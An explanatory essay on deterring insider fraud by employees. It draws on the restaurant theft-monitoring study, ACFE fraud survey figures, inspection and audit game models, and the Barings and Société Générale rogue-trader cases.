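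The software, NCR's Restaurant Guard, searched sales records for these patterns and sent managers a weekly report on each waiter it suspected. To avoid false accusations, it flagged only thefts too blatant to explain away, which came to about $108 a week per restaurant. Managers believed their true losses were considerably larger.

NCR's installers put the software into restaurants on their own schedule, which had little to do with how much theft each restaurant suffered. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that already had the software with others still waiting. NCR also ran the software on old sales records, which revealed earlier thefts that managers had never seen.

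After installation, flagged theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, although the data for some restaurants end before the third month. Nearly all of the reduction came from existing staff stealing less, rather than from honest recruits replacing thieves.

Most of the blatant theft continued. Thefts were flagged in about 13% of the weeks that waiters worked, and the monitoring software lowered that figure by only one or two percentage points. Managers received the evidence every week, so the problem was probably how they responded. A few said they dismissed thieves. Most were reluctant, because new waiters take time and money to train, and acting on the reports would have meant replacing a large part of the staff. Many managers seem instead to have announced the software or let word of it get out. Waiters with a record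 of flagged theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report, which suggests that they left by choice.

In the model's terms, the software sharply raised the chance of being caught for blatant theft (p), while the loss from being caught (L) stayed low. Suppose a waiter can pocket $20 and expects nothing worse than an awkward conversation, which the waiter would pay $10 to avoid. Even if detection were certain, the waiter would still come out $10 ahead, so it wouldn't prevent the theft.

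### What happened to honest work

Staff in the restaurants worked more willingly under closer monitoring, although employers might worry about the opposite effect. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Drink sales rose by $927, or about 10.5%, and average tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from a base of 14.8% of the bill.

Pierce and colleagues first thought that waiters who could no longer steal were working harder for tips to make up the lost income. Their published study, *Cleaning House* (2015), examined four possible explanations, including a sense of fairness and a feeling among staff that managers were watching them more closely in general. According to *Week 11*, a summary by a student named Joe for a university class, the researchers came to doubt the lost-income theory and thought the feeling of closer oversight fitted the results best.

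Some of the extra revenue may also have been money that waiters used to steal in ways the software didn't flag. If so, theft fell by far more than $24 a week. NCR began sending managers weekly productivity rankings of waiters at the same time, which may also have raised revenue. But bartenders improved too, even though the rankings left them out, so the rankings are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

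Whether the software was worth buying depends heavily on the extra sales. Counting only flagged theft, the software saved each restaurant about $1,250 a year. If drinks carry a 60% profit margin, the low end of the industry's range, the increase in drink sales alone was worth about $29,000 a year. Most of the measurable return therefore came from something other than stopping dishonest insiders, as with Google's savings from avoided outages.

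Monitoring can also have unwelcome side effects. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins. They monitored some students' accuracy and penalised mistakes. This improved accuracy only when penalties were harsh, but it made students substantially less punctual whether the penalties were harsh or mild. It had no effect on theft, and 10% of the students stole.

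The researchers were checking for mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore monitoring aimed at theft. But it is some evidence against the idea that people who feel watched in one respect behave better in others. The students had taken a temporary job and had little reason to care what the employer thought of their timekeeping. A waiter who wants good shifts next month has more reason to please the manager.

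People may also switch to a kind of misconduct that nobody is checking. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken reported an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing spending by comparing each village's accounts with an independent engineer's estimate of what the road should have cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points, but officials in the audited villages also gave more of the paid work to relatives. Citing Olken's results, Pierce and colleagues acknowledge that the waiters they studied may have switched from stealing cash to stealing food and drink from the storeroom, which the software could not detect.

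These results support the assumption that many people cheat less when they are more likely to be caught. They are much weaker evidence of how high the chance of being caught, p, must be to deter a saboteur or a spy. Waiters and callers can cheat a little every day and learn from experience what their managers notice. An engineer planning to wipe a company's servers will probably do it only once, for a much larger gain and at the risk of prison.

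### How often employers catch fraud, and how long it takes

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers more serious cases. Investigators in 143 countries and territories each reported the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss across the 2,402 cases was $104,000.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. No other method accounted for more than 5%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Someone considering fraud therefore risks being reported by colleagues as well as being caught by auditors or software.

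An employer can make it easier for those colleagues to report what they see. The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. Some of that gap may have other causes, since organisations with a hotline probably have better controls in general.

The survey can't measure the detection probability directly, because it leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. But how long the discovered frauds lasted gives a rough idea. Half of them lasted 12 months or less. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, that implies a monthly chance of about 5.6%, because 0.944¹² is roughly one half. This assumption fits the other durations fairly well. It predicts that 29% of frauds would be discovered within six months and that 3% would last more than five years, compared with 33% and 5% in the survey.

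At 5.6% a month, the chance of discovery is about 16% over three months and 75% over two years, so p depends heavily on how long the insider continues. The 15% detection rate in the log-review example is close to the chance these fraudsters faced in their first three months. The true monthly rate is lower if some frauds are never discovered. It may be higher for smaller frauds, because investigators reported their largest cases, and large frauds tend to have run for longer.

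Senior people generally stole more and escaped discovery for longer.

| Offender's position | Median loss | Median duration | Dismissed | No internal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Executives usually have a higher salary and more reputation to lose than clerks, which should make them easier to deter, but these figures suggest that their power inside the organisation offsets much of this effect.

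### What offenders actually lose

Employers dismissed 68% of the offenders and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Of those referred cases, 72% ended in a conviction, mostly through guilty pleas, so about 39% of the frauds that investigators uncovered led to a conviction.

A rational insider would therefore not count the full cost of prison as a certain loss. Consider again the engineer who could steal $100,000 and would lose $900,000 if caught. Suppose that $100,000 of that loss comes from being dismissed and the other $800,000 from a conviction. With a 68% chance of dismissal and a 39% chance of conviction, the expected loss after being caught is

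0.68 × $100,000 + 0.39 × $800,000 ≈ $380,000.

The deterrence threshold then rises from 10% to about 21% (100,000/480,000), so a log review that catches 15% of attempts would no longer deter this engineer.

A company can decide whether to call the police, though it can't set prison sentences. If this company referred every case, and 72% still ended in conviction, the expected loss would rise to about $644,000. The threshold would fall to about 13%, and the same log review would deter the engineer again. In practice the conviction rate would probably fall, because some of the cases that employers now don't report lack good evidence.

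Employers have been referring fewer cases. They referred 69% in the 2008 edition of the survey and 54% in this year's, the lowest figure so far. Among organisations that made no referral, 51% thought internal discipline was punishment enough, and 35% feared bad publicity. Keeping a case quiet may be sensible for a company that has just suffered a fraud, but it also teaches any employees who hear about it that the consequences of being caught are milder than they thought.

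The survey also found that about 56% of organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. Even if the offenders had spent the money, they had the use of it, so for many of these frauds G/L is a more realistic threshold than G/(G + L). For the engineer with an expected loss of $380,000, that threshold is about 26%.

### Certainty and severity

In the model, the chance of being caught (p) is multiplied by the loss from being caught (L), so raising one achieves little while the other stays close to zero. The restaurants had good information about blatant thieves but mostly took little action against them, and much of the theft continued. The students sorting coins made fewer mistakes under monitoring only when mistakes were expensive. Strict rules likewise achieve little at a company that has no means of detecting violations.

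Most research on deterrence in information security relies on questionnaires. *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (Safa, Maple and colleagues, 2019) found that employees who thought punishment more certain or more severe had less favourable attitudes to security misconduct. Making misconduct harder, riskier or less rewarding also affected attitudes. Removing excuses and reducing provocations, such as disputes and stress at work, had no significant effect.

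These answers are weaker evidence than how the callers and waiters behaved. People may overstate their respect for the rules, and someone planning a theft has good reason to. A person's general attitude to misconduct is also weak evidence of what they would do if they could steal $100,000.

Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel combined the results of many earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (2019). They found that sanctions reduced misconduct overall, and that deterrence theory predicted behaviour better where the misconduct was malicious, which gives some support to a model of deliberate harm. The effects were also stronger in national cultures where people are more accepting of hierarchy and less comfortable with uncertainty, so a multinational company shouldn't assume that a policy that worked in one office will work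 equally well in another.

None of this shows that the certainty of being caught deters insiders more than the severity of the punishment, though employers usually have more control over detection than over punishment. Even so, an employer that already knows who is stealing and has done nothing should act on that before paying for more monitoring.

### Insiders who do not calculate

Many insiders may never make this kind of calculation. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes employees who deliberately break security rules because the rules get in the way of their work, often believing that they are helping their employer. Some assume that nobody will notice one person in a crowd, or that their own lapses won't matter because enough colleagues follow the rules. Others see colleagues ignoring a rule and don't want to be the only "sucker" who obeys it. According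 to CREST, appeals to costs and benefits change such behaviour in some circumstances, but not reliably.

These employees mean no harm, so the deterrence calculation does not cover them. Their shortcuts still affect it by making malicious acts harder to spot, as routine use of breakglass access does.

Anger is a more serious challenge to the model. For *Simulating Insider Cyber-Threat Risks*, Rich, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues worked with staff from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, who had reviewed dozens of real attacks. The details were confidential, so the group combined them into a fictional case. The insider, Ian Thompson, has worked for eight years at an online exchange for farm products and has the best record in the firm. New managers adopt his ideas without crediting him and tie his bonus to the performance of inexperienced teammates, so his pay falls.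 He also has medical bills and two sons starting college.

Thompson's motive is largely resentment, but he chooses his method carefully. He knows the company's monitoring software flags orders that are large, complicated or involve many new customers, so he sets up false firms and skims money through small orders among a few familiar ones. Before he steals anything, he puts innocent-looking errors into customers' statements to see whether anybody follows them up. Nobody does, and he becomes more confident. Eventually he grows careless and a colleague reports him.

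In effect, Thompson was estimating p by experiment. If someone had asked him about the first few errors, his estimate would have risen before he stole anything, and asking would have cost the company almost nothing. His grievance also added revenge to his gain and made losing the job less painful, because he had come to resent it. An angry insider can therefore have a much higher deterrence threshold than a contented colleague with the same access, and still take care not to be caught.

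In the ACFE survey, 45% of offenders had experienced some trouble at work before or during the fraud, such as a poor performance review, a refused promotion or fear of losing their job. The survey has no figures for honest employees, many of whom have also had bad reviews. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, so most offenders cared about being caught. The survey covers people who enriched themselves, so it is weaker evidence about people who destroy things in a rage. Rhyne and Schultz, though, both tried to avoid being identified.

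Heavy surveillance may also create some of the grievances it is supposed to guard against. Rich and colleagues warn that employees in most businesses may find close scrutiny intrusive and oppressive. In the log-review example, the review catches only 15% of attempts, so each additional attacker who is too angry to be deterred costs the company an expected 85% of $2 million, or $1.7 million. If resentment of the monitoring produced one such attacker every four years, it would cost an average of $425,000 a year, more than the review itself.

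No study here measures how often that happens. The restaurant results suggest that monitoring need not damage morale, at least when managers use it lightly. The call-centre results suggest that the same monitoring can affect people differently depending on whether they feel well treated.

### Giving staff more to lose

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT later argued that employers rely too much on restricting, watching and punishing staff, and should also give them reasons to act in the organisation's interest. They looked at how engaged employees are in their jobs, how connected they feel to colleagues, and whether they believe the organisation values and supports them. Organisations whose staff felt better supported had fewer insider incidents. This is a correlation from a small survey, and having few incidents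 may also make it easier for an organisation to treat its staff generously.

Support can raise L, because someone who likes the job and expects to be promoted has more to lose by being dismissed. It can also lower G, because someone without a grievance gets no satisfaction from hurting the company. In the original example, if better treatment raised the engineer's failure cost from $900,000 to $1.2 million, the deterrence threshold would fall from 10% to under 8% without more monitoring.

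An experiment at another call centre gives some support to this approach. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* covers more than 80 workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying them for their performance relative to one another made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but it also led to considerable cheating and to workers sabotaging their colleagues. Much of this misconduct stopped when the employer added an unexpected bonus. Thompson's fictional employer had also caused part of its own problem by the way it paid people.

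A bonus is unlikely to win over an insider who needs far more money than the employer would pay. Contractors who are about to leave, as Curry was, may have little reason to care how well the company treats people who stay.

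## How often to audit: a game between employer and employee

So far, the employer has chosen a detection probability and the employee has responded to it, but employers also respond to employees. A company may cut its audits after they find nothing for years, and an employee who notices may start to steal.

Economists analyse this kind of situation as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. A side plays a mixed strategy if it chooses at random with set probabilities, for instance by drawing lots to audit one employee in ten.

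### The inspection game

The engineer in the earlier example could gain $100,000 by theft and would lose $900,000 if caught. The employer can audit the engineer's work at a cost, c, of $20,000. For simplicity, we assume that an audit always catches a theft in time to prevent the harm, H, of $2 million. Each side chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.

| | Engineer complies | Engineer steals |
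|---|---|---|
| Employer audits | Employer −$20,000; engineer $0 | Employer −$20,000; engineer −$900,000 |
| Employer does not audit | Employer $0; engineer $0 | Employer −$2,000,000; engineer +$100,000 |

The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, because under any fixed pair of choices one side would do better by switching. If the employer always audits, the engineer complies and the audits waste money. If the employer then stops auditing, the engineer steals, which makes auditing worthwhile again.

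The engineer is indifferent between stealing and complying when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold, G/(G + L), which is 10% here. An audit costs c and prevents an average harm of vH, where v is the probability that the engineer steals. The employer is therefore indifferent between auditing and not auditing when v = c/H, which is $20,000/$2 million, or 1%. This can describe one engineer who steals with 1% probability, or a workforce in which one engineer in a hundred steals and the employer can't tell which one.

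If a new law doubles the engineer's failure cost, L, to $1.8 million, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 100,000/1,900,000, or about 5.3%. The theft rate stays at 1% because it equals c/H, which does not depend on L.

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) explained this result using the example of speeding. When fines go up, drivers slow down at first. The police then have less reason to watch the roads, so they cut back, and drivers speed up again. In his model, rewards for good behaviour also eventually reduce enforcement and leave the rate of offending unchanged. Tsebelis thought Becker's economics of crime was wrong to treat the police as if they didn't react to what people do.

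The higher penalty doesn't even save the employer money. At the original rates, the employer spends an average of $2,000 on audits and loses $18,000 to thefts it doesn't audit (90% × 1% × $2 million), for a total of $20,000. After the penalty doubles, it spends about $1,050 on audits and loses about $18,950 to theft, again totalling $20,000.

Cheaper audits would reduce theft. If an audit cost $10,000, the equilibrium rate of theft would fall to 0.5%, because auditing would be worthwhile on weaker suspicion. But an audit that comes too late to prevent the harm gives the employer little immediate benefit beyond the chance to remove a thief. An employer that considers only that benefit won't audit, and an engineer who foresees this will steal.

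This result applies only once both sides have adjusted, and Tsebelis accepted that higher penalties could plausibly reduce offending in the short run. A company that sets its audit budget once a year may take several years to react to a fall in theft. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which revises his game using mainly British research, concludes that harsher punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for people who obey the law. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) re-examines the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour spreads through a population without anyone having to calculate an equilibrium.

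### Announcing the audit rate

The employer can do much better by moving first. If it announces a lottery that gives every engineer an 11% chance of an audit, and engineers believe it will carry the audits out, an engineer who steals would lose $10,000 on average (0.89 × $100,000 − 0.11 × $900,000), so the engineer complies. The employer then pays $2,200 on average for audits and loses nothing to theft, compared with a total of $20,000 in the earlier equilibrium.

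Penalties also matter again. If L doubles, the employer can lower its announced audit rate to just above 5.3%, which costs a little over $1,050, and still prevent the theft.

Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. It works only if the commitment is credible. Once every engineer complies, the employer could save $20,000 each time it quietly skipped an audit, and engineers who suspect it will do this have no reason to believe the 11%. The company therefore has to keep auditing even when its finance director asks why it is paying for audits that never find anything. To make the commitment credible, it could sign a multi-year contract with an outside auditor, draw names by a method that staff can check, and publish the number of audits completed.

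An employer is safer committing to an audit rate than to a fixed number of audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and faces someone who can count them. Suppose the employer has one audit to use over four quarters, and an engineer would lose nine times the gain from a theft if caught. The paper's formula gives a 1/13 chance of an audit in the first quarter. If the employer hasn't used the audit, the chance rises to 1/12 in the second quarter and 1/11 in the third, and the audit is certain in the fourth. The engineer complies until the audit happens, but there is a 3/13 chance (23%) that it happens before the last quarter, and the engineer can then steal safely in the time that remains.

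A separate lottery each quarter, with an 11% chance of an audit, would leave the employee no safe period. It would also average fewer audits, 0.44 a year, although the employer would have to pay for two or more in about 6% of years.

Auditors make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the thefts they examine, the employer has to audit more than 12.5% of engineers to keep the chance of detection above 10%. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an audit wrongly condemned one honest engineer in ten, with the same consequences for the engineer as a correct finding, the required audit rate would rise from 10% to about 11%. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) found that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, announced inspections can still lead to compliance when false alarms are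 possible. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) develops efficient audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification as an open question.

Insiders who can't be deterred change the calculation more. Suppose 0.5% of engineers would steal whatever the risk. At an audit rate just above 10%, the employer pays about $2,000 for audits and loses an average of $9,000 to the undeterred engineers it doesn't audit. The total of about $11,000 is still less than $20,000. But if more than 1% of engineers are undeterred, each audit prevents more than $20,000 of harm on average, and the employer should audit everyone.

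### Many records and few auditors

Most employers have far too few auditors to check everything their employees do. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) takes the example of a hospital whose employees might misuse patients' records. The hospital announces how likely it is to audit each possible violation and how severe the punishment will be. The employee then chooses the violation that benefits them most.

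Suppose a clerk could sell one of three records, worth $3,000, $2,000 and $500, and would lose $4,000 if caught. The hospital can audit only one of them. If it chooses with equal probability, selling the most valuable record still earns the clerk $667 on average. But the audit probabilities needed to deter the three sales are about 43%, 33% and 11%, which add up to 87%. The hospital can therefore deter every sale with a single audit by checking the more valuable records more often.

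If the clerk would lose only $2,000, the thresholds rise to 60%, 50% and 20%, which add up to 130%, so one audit is not enough. The hospital could increase the punishment, but Blocki and colleagues count this as a loss to the hospital because a fearful workplace is less productive. The hospital might instead accept that the clerk will gain from some violation, and set its audit rates so that the clerk prefers a less damaging one. The *Audit Games* method finds the best policy for steering the employee towards each possible violation, or towards none, and then picks the best of these. The calculation is difficult because the audit rate and the punishment are multiplied together, but the method can get as close as needed to the best answer in a practical amount of computing time.

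A second auditor may not help if they cannot check the records most at risk. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014) allow for auditors who can check only certain violations, such as managers who review only their own staff. Suppose only the hospital's privacy auditor may examine the two valuable records. Deterring both sales would take 110% of that auditor's capacity, so the hospital could not deter both even if a finance auditor had time to spare.

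The hospital needs to keep the outcome of each draw secret, but not its audit rates. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit system, like a good encryption method, should remain secure when everyone knows how it works.

### When the employer doesn't know what the insider wants

The games above assume that the employer knows the employee's gains and losses. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) drops this assumption by using adversarial risk analysis, which solves the problem for the employer alone. The employer doesn't need to know the employee's preferences, but must express its uncertainty about them as probability distributions.

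In their model, the organisation first chooses a defence, which the insider can see. The insider then attacks, and the attack succeeds or fails. The organisation may or may not identify the attacker. Finally, it decides whether to upgrade its defences.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the method with three possible defences: software that detects unusual activity, security measures combined with staff training, and random audits. The insider can choose a small, medium or large attack. To predict the choice, the defender simulates 1,000 insiders, drawing each one's preferences and beliefs from the distributions, and works out which attack each would prefer. If 843 of them prefer a large attack, the defender puts its probability at 84.3%.

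They compare this with a defender who guesses the probabilities. The scores below are the defender's average results on an arbitrary scale, where higher is better.

| Defence | Guessed attack probabilities | Probabilities from modelling the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | −9.9 | 8.8 |
| Security measures and training | −7.6 | −10.7 |
| Random audits | −56.8 | −48.2 |

Modelling the insider changes the best choice from training to anomaly detection. The guess was that 80% of attacks against anomaly detection would be small, but in the simulation 84% were large. Large attacks are easier to stop and trace in this example, so the defender prefers to face them.

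The example's inputs are invented, and some are odd. On average, a failed large attack is worth roughly +80 to the insider and a successful one roughly −50, because the insider expects the organisation to strengthen its defences after a success but usually to leave them alone after a failure. The simulated insiders therefore favour large attacks against anomaly detection mainly because those attacks are likely to fail. Few real thieves would choose an attack for that reason. The example also doesn't let the insider stay honest, so its low score for random audits doesn't measure how well audits deter attacks. The general method does allow for an insider who does nothing.

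Joshi and colleagues then add workplace culture, assuming that training is more likely than surveillance or random checks to create a culture in which colleagues report suspicious behaviour and stop attacks early. Training is then again the best option, whether the defender guesses the attack probabilities or models them. An employer could estimate some of the culture figures from staff surveys, but an attacker's preferences are harder to estimate this way. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a way to test how far errors in such inputs affect the recommendation "has yet to be developed".

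### Decoys for insiders with different motives

A honeypot is a decoy file or system that looks valuable but has no real use, so anyone who opens it attracts suspicion. Honeypots are less reliable against insiders than against outsiders, because curious or careless employees open them too, and a dishonest employee may know the network well enough to recognise them.

In *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Huang and Zhu (2020) use a public database of security incidents to divide insiders by motive. They classify 12% as selfish, meaning people who break rules for reasons such as convenience or fun, and 26% as adversarial, which includes spies, thieves and people with a grudge. The other 62% act unintentionally, and the model leaves them out because incentives have little effect on them.

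In the main example, a selfish insider gains 1 unit from opening a real server and loses 0.3 from opening a honeypot. An adversarial insider gains 0.9 or loses 1. Here the share of servers that are honeypots replaces the detection probability, so the thresholds have the form G/(G + L). Selfish insiders stop opening servers when honeypots make up more than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the network. Adversarial insiders stop above 0.9/1.9, or about 47%.

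Between those two figures, decoys deter saboteurs but not selfish employees. The company would not want to deter selfish employees, because the example assumes that their use of real servers contributes to normal work. Few companies could turn half their network into decoys, but the thresholds depend on the illustrative payoffs. If an insider lost nine times as much by opening a honeypot as they gained from a real server, making 10% of the network decoys would be enough to deter them.

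The company can also influence the choice by making real servers look more like honeypots, lengthening the login process so that opening any server is more trouble, or lying about how many honeypots it has. A longer login discourages selfish insiders more than adversarial ones, the opposite of what a company worried about sabotage would want. In Huang and Zhu's simulations, the best way of disguising servers improved the company's average result by 35.6%, and adding false reports about the share of honeypots brought the improvement to 59.3%. The company did best with no honeypots, as long as insiders believed that honeypots made up more than 47% of the servers.

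That bluff seems fragile. Somebody has to install and maintain decoys, so an infrastructure engineer such as Rhyne might know that none exist. An announced audit lottery, by contrast, deters even an employee who knows exactly how it works.

### How exact the numbers need to be

Blocki and colleagues write in their 2014 paper that the inputs to such games "are never known with certainty". An employer rarely knows what an employee could gain by theft, how much they fear dismissal, or how likely they think they are to be caught. Just allowing for offenders who escape conviction raised the engineer's threshold from 10% to about 21%.

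The models are therefore a poor basis for close choices between different kinds of control. In the adversarial risk analysis, the best defence changed when Joshi and colleagues modelled the insider, and changed back when they added culture. An employer that ranks controls using its own estimates should check whether the ranking stays the same under other plausible figures before spending much money based on it.

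Setting an audit rate is easier, because auditing too much costs far less than auditing too little. Auditing at a rate of 25% instead of 11% costs an extra $2,800 per engineer. If the threshold is 21%, the 11% rate deters nobody who is tempted. Even if only one engineer in a hundred would take the opportunity, the employer loses an average of $17,800 per engineer to unaudited thefts. The higher rate is worth paying for if the employer thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that the threshold lies between the two rates.

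## Rogue traders at Barings and Société Générale

The audit games deal with employees who have not yet stolen anything. Someone who has already broken the rules and hidden it faces a different choice, because they already risk punishment. Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, in 1995, and Jérôme Kerviel cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008. Both started by hiding small breaches, then hid much larger ones for years.

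### Account 88888

Leeson arrived in Singapore in April 1992 and was soon trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Barings authorised him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a strategy that carried little risk. According to National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*, he opened account 88888 that July to record trading errors by inexperienced staff. He then used it for unauthorised trades, and by the end of September the account had lost S$8.8 million.

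Leeson came to run both the trading floor and the settlement office, which processes the paperwork for each trade. He therefore needed account 88888 to look empty only on the dates when someone might check it. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a summary of a later High Court case, describes his methods. In 1992 he recorded a payment that arrived from London on 1 October as arriving on 30 September. In most months from February 1993, he had staff make false entries at the month end and reverse them the next day. He also sold options, for which the buyer pays up front, and used the money to cover the shortfall in the account.

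Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister, gave Parliament the official inquiry's figures for Leeson's hidden losses at Barings (Hansard, 1995). The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Leeson had bet that Japanese share prices would rise, and when they fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, he increased his stakes. By 27 February he had lost £827 million. The cost of closing his positions brought the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

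Barings had plenty of warning. In August 1994 its internal auditors recommended taking the settlement office away from Leeson, but managers left him in charge because of his experience and apparent profits. The bank seemed to be lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and managers did not ask why. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange raised concerns about the volume of his trading, and managers assured it that Barings had the money. When an auditor found a discrepancy that month, Leeson invented a deal with an American firm and produced a doctored payment statement.

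On 23 February a settlements clerk from London asked about another discrepancy. Leeson fled the country that night, and Barings collapsed three days later. He pleaded guilty to two charges and received six and a half years in prison. Singapore released him in July 1999, four years and four months after his arrest.

### Confessing or continuing

The inquiry could not establish Leeson's motives, so nobody can say whether he weighed his options. But the model shows why a trader in his position might carry on.

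Suppose an unauthorised bet could earn a trader a $20,000 bonus, and discovery would cost the trader $900,000. The deterrence threshold is 20,000/920,000, or about 2%, so even a weak system of checks should deter the first bet. But suppose the trader makes the bet anyway, perhaps in a panic over an earlier mistake, and hides the loss. Confessing would cost $900,000 for certain, while keeping quiet would cost that much only if someone found out. Silence therefore costs less on average whenever discovery is uncertain. Even if discovery is 90% likely, the average cost of silence is $810,000, so a trader who would have been deterred from the first bet by a 2% risk of discovery is now willing to run a 90% risk to avoid confessing.

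This changes if further wrongdoing brings a further penalty. Let A be the amount added to the punishment of someone who continues and is then caught. Confessing is better if

L < p(L + A), or p > L/(L + A).

If A is zero, confession is worthwhile only when discovery is certain, but if A is as large as L, a detection probability above 50% is enough. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) used the term "marginal deterrence" for the effect of penalties that keep rising with the offence. He pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal $5,000.

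Penalties would have to rise very steeply with the size of the loss to deter a trader who hopes to win the money back. A trader hiding a $10 million loss could make a series of fair double-or-nothing bets, starting with a $10 million stake. Winning erases the loss, and losing doubles it to $20 million, which becomes the next stake. With up to five such bets, the trader has a 97% chance of escaping and a 3% chance (1 in 32) of ending up with a $320 million loss. The bank's average loss is still $10 million, but the trader faces a 3% risk of punishment instead of the certain punishment that would follow a confession. To make confession the better choice, the penalty for losing $320 million would have to be more than 32 times the penalty for losing $10 million, so if the smaller loss meant two years in prison, the larger would have to mean more than 64 years.

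Real markets don't offer such simple bets, and account 88888 lost money consistently. But Leeson's hidden loss did grow about fortyfold between the end of 1993 and the collapse, and he had some reason to hope, because in early February 1995 he briefly won back everything he had lost since the start of the year.

### A hidden profit at Société Générale

Kerviel's case is harder to explain this way, because for part of the time he was hiding a profit. The fullest account is Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's inspectors. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager noticed that he was holding an unhedged position of about €10 million in Allianz shares overnight. The manager reprimanded him informally but missed the fake trades Kerviel was using to conceal the position. By the end of June 2007, Kerviel had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indexes.

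For each real bet, Kerviel entered fake trades in the opposite direction, so that the bank's systems showed little overall risk. The inspectors counted 947 of these. He often chose trades that would start weeks later, because the bank asked the other party to confirm such trades only a few days before the start. He cancelled them before then and entered new ones. To hide profits, he recorded pairs of fake trades that lost money on paper. In one pair, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, an invented loss of €22.7 million. When colleagues asked questions, he lied, and seven times he backed up his story with forged emails.

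At the end of 2007, Kerviel had closed his index bets and was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion. He could not reveal the profit without revealing how he had made it. That gave him a reason to stay silent, but it does not explain why he started again in January and bet €49 billion on a rise. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken money from the bank, but false earnings could bring him a larger bonus. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, he received €60,000 for 2006, asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got half of that.

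Kerviel was caught because he tried to hide his profit. He had covered it with eight fake trades, and in early January he changed the records to name an outside broker as the other party. Staff calculating how much capital the bank needed then found an enormous exposure to that broker. Kerviel gave them explanations they couldn't understand, and later named a different firm as the other party. On 19 January the bank checked with that firm and learned that the trades did not exist. Société Générale closed the €49 billion position over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profit.

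A French court sentenced Kerviel to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. France's highest court upheld the prison sentence but overturned the damages (Cour de cassation, 2014), because the lower court had ignored the bank's own faults (Le Club des juristes, 2016). Another court then reduced the damages to €1 million (Les Petites Affiches, 2016).

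These sentences provide little marginal deterrence. Kerviel caused losses more than 5,000 times those caused by Schultz, the dismissed contractor, but was sentenced to three years, excluding the suspended part, compared with Schultz's two. The two men were, however, tried in different countries for different crimes. Damages can rise with the harm, but no trader can repay billions, so beyond a certain point a larger debt adds no deterrence.

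### Controls that catch the first offence

Since punishment can't grow as fast as the losses, a bank needs to find the first hidden trade quickly, limit how much a trader can bet, or make it easier for traders to own up.

Separation of duties means that nobody both carries out a transaction and records or checks it. It raises p, because a trader who wants to hide a loss has to deceive or recruit someone in another office. The Barings inquiry called separation of duties fundamental to any effective control system, but the High Court judge found that small brokers in Singapore usually combined the two roles and that this added very little to the risk. The judge was deciding what an auditor should have suspected at the time, however, and Leeson's control of both offices did let him produce the month-end entries.

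Société Générale had separate offices, but that was not enough to stop Kerviel. He could still enter and cancel trades himself, and an assistant from the operations division, whose job included checking him, had entered almost 15% of the fake trades. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant, and left the matter to the courts.

Independent reconciliation also raises p. Staff compare the trader's records with those of somebody the trader doesn't control, such as an exchange or a customer. An account that looks empty only on the last working day of the month will pass every month-end check. In a month with 21 working days, a check on a randomly chosen one would find the shortfall about 95% of the time. The check should cover open trades as well as cash balances. Barings' auditors in Singapore had reconciled the balances, and the judge held that they were entitled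 to assume an account showing zero had no open trades.

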